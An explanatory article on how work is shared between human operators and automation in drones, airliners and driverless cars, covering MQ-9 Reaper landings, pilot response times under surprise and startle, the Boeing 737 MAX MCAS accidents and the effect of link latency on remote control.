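# Human operators and automated control in aircraft, drones and driverless cars: response time, risk and emergencies

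## What does it mean for a person to be in the control loop?

People and software share the work of steering, monitoring and correcting modern aircraft, drones and driverless cars. A person needs time to notice a danger, understand it and act. A remote pilot, who flies or supervises an aircraft from a ground station, must also wait for signals to cross a radio link. Software can respond in a fraction of that time, but it relies on its sensors, and a wrong measurement can make it act wrongly. Engineers and regulators describe how the work is shared by saying whether a person is in, on or out of the control loop.

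### A drone sinking too fast

At 50 feet above a runway, an MQ-9 Reaper (a large armed drone of the U.S. Air Force) descending at 800 feet per minute will reach the runway in just under four seconds if nothing changes. The time budget is the time between the first sign of a danger and the last moment at which action can still prevent harm. Here it is shorter than those four seconds, because the aircraft keeps losing height while its descent slows.

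The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9—Operations Procedures* (2023) limits a steady descent to 1,200 feet per minute below 200 feet and 800 feet per minute below 50 feet. A crew that exceeds either limit must go around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away for another attempt. The crew must also go around after a bounce or a pilot-induced oscillation (growing swings of the aircraft caused by corrections that arrive too late).

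During a manual landing, the remote pilot works from a camera picture overlaid with flight data. A second crew member, the sensor operator, watches the approach through a different camera and calls a go-around over the intercom if the descent passes the limit. The pilot adds power and raises the nose. These commands travel to the aircraft by radio, the engine and control surfaces respond, and new readings come back. The sensor operator looks across to check the pilot's throttle and pitch inputs, and confirms aloud that the readings on the altimeter and vertical speed indicator are increasing.

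An autopilot makes the same correction in fewer steps because it doesn't need the radio link or a spoken call. A laser or radar altimeter measures height, other sensors measure vertical speed, and onboard software compares both with the planned descent. If the aircraft is sinking too fast, the software commands more pitch or power and measures again. But if the altimeter reads 20 feet too high, the software will calculate the wrong correction just as quickly. This is partly why the sensor operator monitors automatic approaches too and calls a go-around at the same limits.

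For both the pilot and the autopilot, the aim is a good flare, the nose-up manoeuvre just before touchdown that slows the descent. A late or weak flare can cause a hard landing, in which the aircraft touches down with enough vertical speed to risk damage.

### In the loop, on the loop and out of it

Both corrections follow the same steps: sense, interpret, decide, act and observe the result. Engineers call this a loop because the observed result is the input to the next pass. In *The Reliability of Remotely Piloted Aircraft System Performance under Aeronautical Communication Uncertainties*, Pang, Kendall and Clarke (2025) use a similar model from military theory, the observe-orient-decide-act loop, and include latency, the delay added by sensors, computers and the radio link, in each of its steps. For a remote pilot, the link adds delay twice in every pass. The picture is already old when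 it reaches the ground station, and the aircraft has moved on by the time the pilot's command reaches it.

With a human in the loop, the vehicle does not act until a person commands or approves the action. With a human on the loop, the vehicle acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Under full automation, the vehicle completes the task with nobody commanding or supervising it. Pang and colleagues define "in the loop" more narrowly, as control that needs continuous and direct human input. The wider definition is more useful here because a person who only presses "approve" can still delay an urgent action.

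One Reaper flight can pass through all three arrangements. A pilot near the runway takes off by hand, in the loop. At altitude, the autopilot follows a route while a pilot watches, on the loop. If the satellite connection then fails, the result is lost link, the loss of the radio connection between operator and vehicle, after which the vehicle follows preset rules. The Reaper flies a preset route called its "emergency mission". Crews check the mission's status at least once an hour, and on the way home they delete its waypoints as the aircraft passes them, until the whole route lies within radio range of the airfield crew. Nobody can change the route while the link is down, so the pilot is out of the loop. When the link returns, a pilot can take over and land by hand.

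The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the U.S. civil aviation regulator, includes the preset behaviour in its definition of lost link. In its *Pilot/Controller Glossary* (2023), the term means that the aircraft will perform "a predictable or planned maneuver". The *Pilot/Controller Glossary* (2025) uses a separate term, flyaway, for an aircraft that is out of the pilot's control and does something unplanned. The difference matters in an emergency because air traffic controllers can clear a path for a drone whose route they know.

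"Automated" therefore describes a task better than a whole aircraft. Shively (2017), in *Autonomy and Automation*, a working paper for a panel of the International Civil Aviation Organization, gives the example of a drone that navigates between waypoints automatically while its pilot handles communication by hand. Shively also cites a model by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens that splits a single task into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, each of which software may take over to a different degree. A ground-proximity alarm, for instance, detects and interprets the hazard but leaves the pilot to pull on the controls.

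The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) also works task by task, and sorts automation by what remains for the pilot to do:

| Category | Can the software perform the task? | Must the pilot watch? | Can the pilot perform the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative | Yes | No | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes | No | No |

The person is in the loop with assistive automation and on the loop with supervised automation. Alternative and autonomous software, in the last two rows, both count as full automation while the software is running. Alternative automation may not work in every condition, so the pilot does the task when conditions go beyond the software's design. Autonomous software has to cope with every possible condition because no one else can do that task.

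People disagree about what "autonomous" means, though. Shively would reserve the word for software whose behaviour nobody can reliably predict from its inputs. By that definition, a drone on lost link is automated rather than autonomous, because it follows fixed rules. The international drone manual that Shively was criticising called any operation without pilot intervention autonomous, and excluded autonomous operations from the panel's work. Read literally, this excluded lost link, for which the panel was supposed to write standards.

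### Ways to connect a person to a vehicle

A pilot on board can look out of the window, feel the aircraft move and reach the controls. A remote pilot with direct control has the controls but cannot feel the aircraft move. The simplest form of direct remote control is external piloting, which involves very little automation. *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (Williams, 2006) describes the external pilot keeping the drone in sight and moving its control surfaces with joysticks on a hand-held box, much as a hobbyist flies a model aeroplane. When the drone flies toward the pilot, a command to turn left sends it to the pilot's right. Williams lists this inconsistent mapping among the flight-control problems behind drone accidents.

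A supervisor selects a route, an altitude or a landing, and software works the controls. The U.S. Army's Gray Eagle, for example, takes off and lands without any operator interaction, according to Mitani's *Gray Eagle Armed Persistence* (2025). Supervising an aircraft requires different knowledge from flying it by hand. Kurt Carraway, a former instructor on the Global Hawk surveillance drone, told a workshop that his unit spent much more time teaching the aircraft's logic than teaching good landings, because the aircraft lands itself (National Academies, *Considerations for a Remote Pilot in Command*, 2018). He said a pilot who does not understand that logic will struggle to anticipate what the aircraft will do after a failure.

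Supervision also lets one person watch several aircraft. The industry increasingly calls this person a "vehicle supervisor", according to Aerospace America. Military supervisors already track several tactical drones at once, though NASA research suggests a limit to how many aircraft one person can monitor.

Driverless cars add a more distant role, that of an adviser. In remote assistance, a person far away advises a car that continues to drive itself. Remote driving, in which the distant person controls steering and speed, poses most of the same difficulties as piloting a drone remotely.

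A person's location does not determine whether they are in the loop. An airline pilot in the cockpit is on the loop when the autopilot is engaged, while a supervisor thousands of miles away is in the loop whenever the aircraft has to wait for their approval.

### Why two crews fly one drone

For most of the Reaper's history, two crews shared each flight. The launch and recovery element, a crew at or near the airfield, handled takeoff and landing. The mission control element, usually in another country, flew the aircraft in between. Creech Air Force Base's *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial CAP capabilities* describes the handover. The local crew controls the drone over a direct line-of-sight radio link, powers up the satellite terminal on board and passes control to the distant crew. At the end of the mission, the distant crew hands the aircraft back.

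Munguia, in *SLR*, an Air Force article on the Reaper, explains that manual takeoffs and landings use line-of-sight links to reduce delay. A pilot of the smaller Predator drone likewise told U.S. Air Forces Central that "the time delay is not optimal for taking off and recovering aircraft." At cruising height, the autopilot holds the aircraft steady and the ground is far away, so a slightly late command does no harm. Fifty feet above a runway, the same delay uses up much of the less than four seconds available.

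Splitting the crew meant that, as Munguia reports, most Reaper crews had never launched or landed the aircraft they flew. It also requires transferring control between stations in flight, which Williams found to be a source of accidents. The U.S. Air Force classes this handoff as a critical phase of flight, along with takeoff and landing, and requires the incoming pilot to know the state of both the aircraft and the ground station before taking control.

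Automatic landing, in which software controls the approach, flare and touchdown, removes the main reason for having local pilots. The software makes the quick corrections on board, without waiting for a link, and a crew connected by satellite can supervise. An Air Force test squadron showed in July 2021 that a Reaper could land this way. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite* reports that an exercise away from base then needed 10 maintainers on the ground, compared with about 55 on earlier deployments. The squadron that used to teach manual takeoff and landing flew its last line-of-sight sorties on 22 May 2025 and now flies every phase by satellite, according to O'Shea in *11th ATKS officially becomes part of 25th ATKW*.

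So the Air Force has moved the pilot from in the loop to on the loop for the most delicate part of the flight. Munguia's claim that crews can still "intervene immediately" if something unsafe happens is too strong, because an intervention by satellite has to cross the same link whose delay ruled out manual landings.

### Speed, judgement and answerability

People arguing about whether to trust the person or the machine tend to conflate three questions: which acts faster, which judges better, and who is accountable.

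When a designer has anticipated a correction, such as raising the nose when the descent is too steep, onboard software will almost always respond faster than a person, and the difference will be greater if the person is operating remotely.

The right response depends on the cause of the trouble. If a gust has pushed the Reaper down, the standard correction is the right one and the autopilot will probably make it well. If the altimeter has failed, or a truck has driven onto the runway, the right action depends on something the software may be unable to measure, but a person watching the camera picture may notice it. The FAA credits automation with reducing losses of control, mid-air collisions and crashes of airworthy aircraft into terrain. It also notes that designers work from assumptions about aircraft, pilots and conditions, and that pilots have traditionally managed the situations designers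 did not anticipate. But pilots who rely on automation get less practice at the tasks they may have to take over, and Carraway warned the workshop that a remote pilot's awareness of the situation is likely to deteriorate as automation increases.

People and companies remain responsible, however fast the software is. Under the FAA's scheme, the manufacturer is responsible for making sure the system performs its intended function, and the pilot is responsible for conducting each flight safely, with support from the operating company. The agency advises against words such as "teaming" and "assistant", arguing that automation is a tool and that treating it as a person misleads people about what it can do.

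Authority is the power to make the final decision when person and machine disagree. Rules can limit a person's authority without changing who is responsible. U.S. Air Force commanders may authorise suitably equipped Reapers to land automatically with no visibility. Once such an approach has begun in cloud, the Air Force forbids the pilot to disengage the automatic system except for safety of flight or when an air traffic controller directs it.

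This leaves open whether the answerable person can do anything in time. In proceedings published by the National Academies, the researcher Amy Pritchett proposed as one principle that the responsible agent should make the decisions "not just in theory but through hands-on awareness and execution". A remote pilot supervising an automatic landing can meet that standard when the aircraft is a mile from the runway and there is time to study the approach and call a go-around. When the aircraft is fifty feet up, with less than four seconds left and commands still having to cross a satellite link, the pilot is just as answerable but may be able to do very little.

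## How long does a pilot on board take to respond to an emergency?

A pilot in the cockpit has no radio link to wait for, but still needs several seconds to respond to most unexpected failures. In simulators, airline pilots have responded in about two seconds to a stall they knew was coming, and in more than forty seconds to an unreliable airspeed reading. Moving a control takes well under a second. Most of the difference is the time pilots take to work out what is wrong.

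### The stages of a response

If an engine fails on a twin-engined aircraft just after takeoff, the pilot first has to detect a change, such as the nose swinging to one side. The pilot then has to recognise that an engine has failed and work out which one, decide what to do, and push a rudder pedal. The rudder then takes a moment to stop the swing.

Response time runs from the first sign of a problem to the operator's first corrective action, so it covers detection, recognition, decision and movement. The aircraft's reaction comes on top. The pilot can prevent the harm only if:

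detection + recognition + decision + movement + aircraft's reaction < time until harm

The time budget already leaves room for the aircraft to react, which gives a shorter form of the same test:

response time < time budget

NASA researchers Consiglio, Wilson and colleagues timed parts of this sequence separately. *Human in the Loop Simulation Measures of Pilot Response Delay* describes their experiment, in which 48 commercial transport pilots used software that warned of conflicts with other aircraft and proposed new routes. On average, the pilots took 15.4 seconds to respond to a warning by requesting a new route, 9.9 seconds to review the proposals and load one into the flight computer, and 7.2 seconds to check it again and execute it. Together, these steps took 32.5 seconds of pilot time per course change.

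The pilots did not have to rush, because these warnings appeared six to ten minutes before the aircraft would come too close. Their response times were therefore measured during careful work, not in an emergency. The differences between pilots still matter for emergencies, because a system designed for the average pilot will leave the slowest pilots without enough time. Half the pilots averaged less than about 12.5 seconds for the first reaction, while the slowest averaged 84 seconds.

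When a collision is much closer, an onboard system called TCAS issues an instruction to climb or descend, and procedures call for the pilot to act within 5 seconds. This is reasonable partly because the instruction leaves the pilot little to recognise or decide. Pilots who have to spot other aircraft by eye take 10 to 12.5 seconds to respond, according to FAA and Defense Department figures cited by Consiglio and colleagues.

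### Why more alarms and more choices take longer

In a laboratory, a person takes roughly a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on. They already know where the light is, what it means and what to do, so they have almost nothing to recognise or decide. They take longer when there are several lights, each with its own button. Reaction time rises by a roughly constant amount each time the number of equally likely choices doubles, a pattern called Hick's law.

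A cockpit failure is harder to respond to because alarms do not correspond one-to-one with correct responses. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that one fault in a highly integrated aircraft can set off several alerts, because each connected system registers it. The pilot then has to find the common cause and choose which checklist to start with. The report also cites research showing that competing alerts can exceed a pilot's mental capacity and narrow their attention, so that they respond late or deal with the wrong problem first.

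Some alerts are also wrong. When an engine exploded on a Qantas A380 in 2010, the debris cut hundreds of cables and corrupted the sensor readings. Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Replace Copilots on Passenger Jets?* reports that the crew had to ignore many messages, including a suggestion to move fuel from undamaged tanks into damaged ones. A crew in this position has to check each instruction before following it, which takes time.

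Faulty airspeed readings cause especially long delays. A false reading can look like a real change of speed, so the pilot has to compare several instruments before trusting any of them. In *Test pilot and airline pilot differences*, Zheng, Lu and colleagues found that airline pilots took 42.6 seconds on average to react to unreliable airspeed, compared with 23.4 seconds for test pilots.

### What surprise and startle do

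Surprise is a mismatch between what a pilot expects and what happens. Startle is a brief involuntary reaction to a sudden event, and it can delay or disrupt the pilot's response. A pilot may be surprised but not startled when a display quietly goes blank, and startled but not surprised by a thunderclap in a forecast storm.

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, tested 20 airline pilots in a moving simulator. The pilots first practised recovering from stalls, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. Each pilot then faced the same stall twice, once announced and once as a surprise. For the surprise, the researchers told the pilot that the experiment had moved on to illusions of motion, then triggered the stall while the pilot was looking down to rate their motion sickness. Half the pilots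 had the surprise stall first.

Pilots took an average of 2.0 seconds to make their first control input when they were warned of the stall, and 4.1 seconds when they were not. Recovery should begin with lowering the nose, before any strong turn of the wheel or push on the rudder. Sixteen pilots did this when they expected the stall, but only six did when it surprised them.

Landman and colleagues acknowledge that part of the extra two seconds probably comes from looking away from the instruments, so the delay is not due to surprise alone. But pilots do look away in real flight, and some participants called the distraction realistic.

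All 20 pilots recovered, but the aircraft's response can take longer than the pilot's. When the stall was a surprise, the aircraft took another 22 seconds to stop descending after the pilot's first input, and it lost 1,693 feet on average. Pilots who expected the stall still lost 1,508 feet. If the aircraft behaved the same way close to the ground, the average pilot would have crashed after a stall at 1,000 feet, with or without a warning.

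Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) tried to separate startle from surprise in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*. They had 26 professional pilots fly a simulated light twin-engined aircraft through eight scenarios, including an engine failure, a lightning strike and two uneventful flights. The pilots also listened to a series of numbers and clicked a button once for odd numbers and twice for even ones. Slower clicking indicated that the pilot had less attention to spare.

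Each extra point on a five-point startle scale went with a delay of 49 milliseconds in the side task. Surprise had no significant effect once the researchers had allowed for startle and for differences between the scenarios. Having to control the aircraft mattered far more than either. Compared with a quiet test on the runway, the engine failure slowed the pilots' clicks by 0.46 seconds and cut correct answers by 30 percentage points. The lightning strike, which pilots rated the most startling event, slowed the clicks by only 0.12 seconds, and the effect soon faded. The pilots knew that the side task came second to flying, so adding these delays directly to a response time would be a mistake. The results do suggest that a bang by itself disrupts a pilot only slightly, and much less than a bang followed by a difficult flying task.

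Martin, Murray and Bates (2013), in *Pathological Reactions*, startled 18 airline pilots during a simulated approach in cloud. The startle came 40 feet above decision altitude, the height at which a pilot who cannot see the runway must go around. At a typical descent rate of 700 feet per minute, an aircraft descends 40 feet in about three and a half seconds. Five pilots performed normally, six were slightly late and seven did very poorly. Three pilots continued descending below 100 feet above the ground, and two landed from severely unstable approaches.

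The group of seven includes pilots who impulsively went around at once, which the researchers also counted as a poor reaction. The cloud reached 100 feet below decision altitude, so these pilots would have had to go around a few seconds later anyway. Going around early is a much smaller mistake than descending without being able to see.

The body reacts to a startling event well before the person consciously processes it. Martin and colleagues cite experiments in which the first signs of the startle reflex appeared after 14 milliseconds, while conscious processing of something new takes more than 500 milliseconds. After a severe startle, thinking and hand coordination can suffer for up to 30 seconds. A few people freeze. One pilot told the researchers about a captain who set up a steep descent on approach and then stopped responding. The first officer warned him repeatedly, tried to take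 control and even hit him. The captain recovered only when the aircraft came out of the cloud heading for an apartment building, which it avoided with a last-minute manoeuvre.

### Why an announced drill understates the delay

Pilots regularly practise emergencies and do well in these exercises. When Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) gave 18 active Boeing 747 pilots emergencies that matched their training, all of them responded correctly. But Landman and colleagues report that, in the same study, pilots responded more slowly to unexpected events and had trouble applying procedures they had learned.

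A pilot who knows that a stall is coming watches the right instrument and has the recovery ready. The drill therefore measures little more than how long the pilot takes to notice a cue and move the controls. It leaves out most of the time a pilot would need in a real failure to recognise the problem and decide what to do. Even the surprised pilots in the stall experiment had an advantage over a pilot on an ordinary flight, because they had practised the recovery earlier in the same session.

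A European research project described in *Startle Update* (Rosenkrans, 2015) came closer to ordinary conditions by briefing crews for one problem and giving them another. Crews expected an approach with limited fuel and a thunderstorm moving away. After they abandoned the approach, the autopilot's heading control failed and they had to fly by hand. Birds then hit the engines. In the Boeing 747 version, one engine failed and two others surged, meaning the airflow through them became unstable. Two-thirds of the 747 crews followed the procedure for several failed or stalled engines, although they had been trained to use the one for a surging engine. In the Airbus A320 version, only three of eight crews stabilised their engines.

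All the crews landed, but some hurried back to the airport and skipped checklists, or chose a runway with a tailwind. Some of them would have had short response times, even though they made the mistake of acting before they had correctly diagnosed the problem.

### What long monitoring does to attention

On most flights the autopilot flies for hours, so the pilots are on the loop, monitoring it, when trouble starts. A pilot who has been flying by hand already knows the aircraft's speed and trim and how hard the controls are to move. A pilot who has been monitoring has to find these out first and takes longer to recognise the problem. The European project started from the concern that pilots sometimes struggle to change quickly from monitoring a very reliable system to flying and making decisions. Drivers who take over from automation have the same difficulty.

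Reliable automation makes the problem worse, because a pilot who has watched an autopilot work correctly for years has little reason to expect a failure on any particular flight. Boredom also reduces attention. Sami Makaleinen, a computer scientist quoted by Communications of the ACM, argues that conversation with a second pilot helps to counter it, though this is expert opinion rather than a measured result. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has similar worries about leaving one pilot alone at the controls during cruise. It concluded that airlines could not yet show this to be as safe as flying with two, partly because present automation cannot cope with a pilot who is tired, incapacitated or still groggy from sleep.

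In several FAA studies, general aviation pilots, who fly smaller aircraft outside the airlines, took many seconds, and in some cases many minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction. Airline crews have more training and usually a second pilot, so these times do not apply directly to them. A slow drift that triggers no alarm could still go unnoticed in an airliner for some time.

### The response time that certification assumes

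Before an airliner can enter service, its manufacturer must show the FAA what happens when parts fail. Many of these failures are survivable only if the pilot acts, so the manufacturer needs a figure for how long the pilot will take to respond. *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), by the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), a trade group, explains where these figures come from.

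Under FAA guidance, test pilots wait before correcting a failure they triggered on purpose, to imitate the delay of a pilot who did not expect it. They wait at least one second for recognition, then one to three seconds for reaction, depending on the phase of flight. A separate rule uses a three-second movement of the trim to test whether an aircraft remains controllable. Trim adjusts the tail so that the pilot does not have to keep pushing or pulling on the controls.

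After the 737 MAX accidents, a panel of aviation authorities called the Joint Authorities Technical Review examined these numbers. It found that manufacturers seemed to rely on the test-flight guidance when designing aircraft, and assumed that an ordinary pilot would respond correctly within four seconds. The panel could not find any studies that supported the recognition and reaction times. Manufacturers had to justify their recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

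A four-second limit is plausible for a single, obvious failure that pilots have recently practised. The 20 surprised pilots in the stall experiment took an average of 4.1 seconds to make their first input. But a limit close to the average is too short for many pilots, and most of the 20 did not begin the recovery correctly. Four seconds is far too short when the signs are confusing, as with unreliable airspeed.

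### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines than earlier 737s had. At a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to counter this. It worked during manual flight with the flaps retracted. When a sensor measured too high an angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. A high reading from only one of the aircraft's two sensors was enough to trigger this.

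Pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with switches on the control wheel. But if the measured angle of attack stayed high, MCAS would move the stabiliser again five seconds after they released the switches. To disable MCAS, the crew had to use two cutout switches that disconnected the electric trim motor.

Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted trim movement and counter it with the normal controls. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away any extra force on the control column and, if the movement continued, follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes using the cutout switches. On this basis, Boeing classified a false activation as "major", a less serious category with less strict safety requirements than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

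Boeing checked these assumptions in a simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would, but did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. The test pilots therefore faced a moving trim wheel, heavier controls and a falling nose, without the other alarms that a bad sensor would set off.

As Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, its left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's control column began to shake, which is a stall warning. His airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's, and the first officer asked air traffic control for the correct values. Once the flaps were up, MCAS, an automated flight control system, trimmed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew trimmed it back, and MCAS activated again. Later in the flight, this happened more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew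 did not fully counter the last few movements, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

This crew responded early, if response time is measured to the first corrective action, and they corrected repeatedly, but they did not diagnose the fault. A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They noticed the automatic trim after it had activated several times, and the captain turned off the electric trim with the cutout switches. When he turned it back on, the problem returned, so he cut it off again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

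After the Lion Air accident, the FAA ordered that the flight manual include the symptoms and an instruction to leave the switches in the cutout position. Four months later, on 10 March 2019, the left sensor of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59 degrees higher than the right shortly after takeoff. MCAS trimmed the nose down for 9 seconds. The captain began to trim the nose back up about 3 seconds after MCAS stopped, or roughly 12 seconds after it started, but he reversed only part of the movement. He fully countered a second activation, and the crew then moved the switches to cutout.

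This stopped MCAS but left the aircraft trimmed nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, a sign that the switches were no longer in cutout. Five seconds later MCAS activated again, the nose dropped, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

A late response uses up available time and makes the remaining task harder. At a trim rate of about 0.27 degrees per second, the stabiliser moves about 1.1 degrees if the crew responds in 4 seconds, and about 2.4 degrees if the movement lasts 9 seconds. The slower crew has more than twice as much to undo, and if it undoes only part, the next activation starts from a worse position.

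In its 2019 report, the NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect the pilots' response. The crews on the three flights reacted differently from one another, and none reacted as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB was working from preliminary information and said it was not analysing the pilots' actions.

Of the three crews that faced the fault, only the previous Lion Air crew landed safely. Their landing shows that pilots could survive the fault, but a safety assessment that depends on the pilots' response needs almost every crew to succeed.

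### What has changed since

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019. Before the FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors and to activate only once each time the angle becomes too high. Boeing also limited how far MCAS can move the trim, so that pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. These changes are more dependable than asking pilots to react faster, because they make a quick, correct diagnosis less necessary.

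The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing and other manufacturers to reassess failures that require an immediate pilot response, considering every alert that might accompany them. It also asked for tested methods of checking assumptions about how pilots respond, and for displays that show pilots which action to take first.

A 2020 US law on aircraft certification will bar the FAA from certifying a new or modified large airliner unless the manufacturer has used realistic pilot response times, based on test data, analysis or other technical validation. This requirement takes effect only after the FAA has issued regulations following an expert review. The law also calls for evaluations by airline pilots with different levels of experience.

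EASA published guidance on human factors in failure assessments in 2022. In a proposal reported by FlightGlobal, it acknowledged that crews may not respond as manufacturers assume. The US FAA aimed to revise its guidance on determining pilot reaction times by the end of 2025, according to Broderick's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update*.

In December 2024 the manufacturers' association GAMA published a guide to predicting crew errors, and in December 2025 it published another on choosing pilots for tests. The choice of pilots can change the result a great deal. In the unreliable-airspeed experiment, the delay was 23 seconds for test pilots and 43 seconds for airline pilots, so a manufacturer that tested only test pilots would have underestimated how long airline pilots needed.

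## How much does distance slow a remote operator?

A remote pilot has to notice, recognise, decide and act like any other pilot, and also has to wait for the link. The wait can be under a tenth of a second on a short direct link, but the round trip through a satellite usually takes between half a second and two seconds. These delays are shorter than the four seconds that airline pilots took to respond to a surprise stall. However, a second of latency slows the remote pilot by more than a second, because the pilot has to wait again for the result of every correction and correct more gently because of the delay.

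### One correction, from camera to control surface

When a gust pushes down the nose of a drone, the onboard camera captures the change in its next frame. An encoder compresses the picture to fit the radio channel, the link carries it to the ground station, and a decoder unpacks it for the screen. The pilot sees that the horizon has moved and pulls back on the stick. The ground station turns this movement into a command and sends it back over the link. An onboard computer passes the command to a motor that moves the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that raises or lowers the nose. The pilot sees the nose rise only after a new picture has travelled from the camera to the screen.

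Distance adds very little delay on a direct link, since a radio signal travels 150 kilometres in half a millisecond. Video processing can add much more. Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, measured the delay in each direction on a research system for driving a car remotely over WiFi. The median one-way delay was 62 milliseconds for video and 8 to 10 milliseconds for commands, so the round trip took about 70 milliseconds. Video was slower mainly because the equipment had to compress, buffer and unpack it.

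Satellite control is slower. Thirtyacre's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* gives a typical one-way latency of 0.25 to 1.0 seconds, or 0.5 to 2.0 seconds for the round trip. The 0.25-second figure is largely due to distance. A geostationary satellite, which stays above one point on the equator, is about 36,000 kilometres up, so a signal takes at least 0.24 seconds to reach it and come back down. Faster computers cannot shorten that travel time. Ground networks and equipment along the route add the rest of the delay.

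A Reaper descending at 800 feet per minute loses between 7 and 27 feet during one satellite round trip.

### What the link leaves out

A remote pilot can't feel the aircraft moving, hear the engine or see the ground passing at the edge of their vision. *Human factors issues in UAV platform and sensor control* (1999), a paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, lists low update rates, transmission delays and zoomed-in pictures among the problems with drone video. Zooming in shows more detail but cuts out the surroundings that help a pilot judge speed and direction.

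A single camera also gives a flat picture, without the depth that two eyes provide. This probably matters less than the narrow view. Two eyes help most with nearby objects, and even a pilot in the cockpit judges height above a runway largely from the runway's shape and texture.

These missing cues lengthen the response time, in addition to any delay from the link. When an engine fails on one side, a pilot on board can feel the aircraft swing, while a remote pilot has to see it. The remote pilot also can't feel whether a correction is working and has to judge from the delayed picture.

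### Why a delay does more than postpone a correction

In the 1960s, the American engineer Duane McRuer and his colleagues studied people steering aircraft and simulators. They found that people adapt to the aircraft they are flying, so that person and aircraft together behave in much the same way across many different aircraft. His crossover model describes this combined behaviour as:

ω·e^(−τs)/s

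The formula relates the error the pilot sees to the aircraft's movement. The letter ω (omega) is how quickly the pilot and aircraft correct errors, in radians per second. If ω is 2, a one-degree error makes the nose move back at two degrees per second. The letter τ (tau) is the total delay in seconds, including the person, the link and the aircraft. The term e^(−τs) means the movement comes τ seconds after the error. Dividing by s means adding up over time, as a steady rate of turn adds up to a change of angle. The variable s lets engineers write delays and sums as ordinary algebra.

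Delay is dangerous because errors can swing back and forth. A correction that lags by half a swing pushes the aircraft the wrong way. The adding-up already accounts for a quarter of a swing, which is π/2 radians or 90 degrees, and the delay accounts for a further ωτ. The phase margin is what remains before the lag reaches half a swing:

phase margin = π/2 − ωτ

The swings never die out at a margin of zero, and they grow when the margin is negative. Designers commonly aim for a margin of 45 degrees, or π/4, which the pilot gets by correcting at ω = π/(4τ).

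| Total delay τ | Example | ω for a 45-degree margin | Time to remove about four-fifths of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | Pilot on board | 2.6 radians per second | 0.6 s |
| 0.55 s | Remote pilot, 0.25 s round trip | 1.4 radians per second | 1.1 s |
| 1.5 s | Remote pilot, 1.2 s round trip by satellite | 0.5 radians per second | 3.0 s |

The examples assume that the person and aircraft account for 0.3 seconds. This is much shorter than the response times to cockpit failures because a pilot who is already tracking a small error has nothing to diagnose.

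The last column is calculated from the formula. The aircraft does not respond for the first τ seconds, then removes π/4 of the error, or 79 percent, over the next τ seconds. Each second of latency therefore adds two seconds to the correction, one spent waiting and one because the pilot has to correct more gently. A three-second correction is almost useless for a Reaper at 50 feet, with less than four seconds left.

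### How a brisk correction turns into an oscillation

Suppose a pilot who usually corrects at 2.6 radians per second in a cockpit does the same from a ground station. A total delay of 0.55 seconds reduces the margin from 45 degrees to 7.5, and the aircraft swings many times before it settles. A total delay of 1.5 seconds reduces the margin to minus 135 degrees.

In the second case, the nose starts one degree too low. Nothing happens for 1.5 seconds. The nose then rises at 2.6 degrees per second for another 1.5 seconds, because the pilot's inputs still reflect the uncorrected error. By then it is almost three degrees too high. The pilot pushes forward to correct this larger error, and the next swing is larger again, which makes this a pilot-induced oscillation. A pilot who corrected at 0.5 radians per second would overshoot by only about 0.3 degrees, and the swings would then die away.

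Each of the brisk pilot's inputs would be right if the picture were current. The pilot can recover by making smaller, slower corrections or by briefly making none. This is hard near the ground, where the pilot feels pressed to act faster because there is little time, and a mistake can end in a hard landing.

McRuer's model describes a practised person tracking a continuous error with a constant delay, but the delays on real links vary. The model also does not predict how long someone will take to understand a failure.

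### What people do when the controls lag

Thirtyacre's dissertation, *The Effects of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Command and Control Latency* (2021), describes a test of how much delay skilled pilots can tolerate. Twenty-nine fighter pilots each flew 12 dogfights in a virtual-reality simulator against a software opponent. The simulator delayed their inputs by 0 to 1.25 seconds, in quarter-second steps, to represent the signal's whole round trip. Half the fights began head-on at 450 knots and half side by side at 250 knots. A pilot scored 1 for being directly behind the opponent and pointing at it, and −1 for being directly in front.

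With no added delay, the average score was 0.54 in the fast fights and 0.66 in the slow ones. With a delay of 1.25 seconds, the averages fell to 0.13 and 0.19. A delay of 0.25 seconds made no significant difference, and the pilots often did not notice it. In a preliminary trial, pilots often hit the ground when the delay was 1.5 seconds or longer. A satellite round trip usually takes 0.5 to 2.0 seconds, which ranges from delays at which these pilots could still fight to delays at which they could barely fly.

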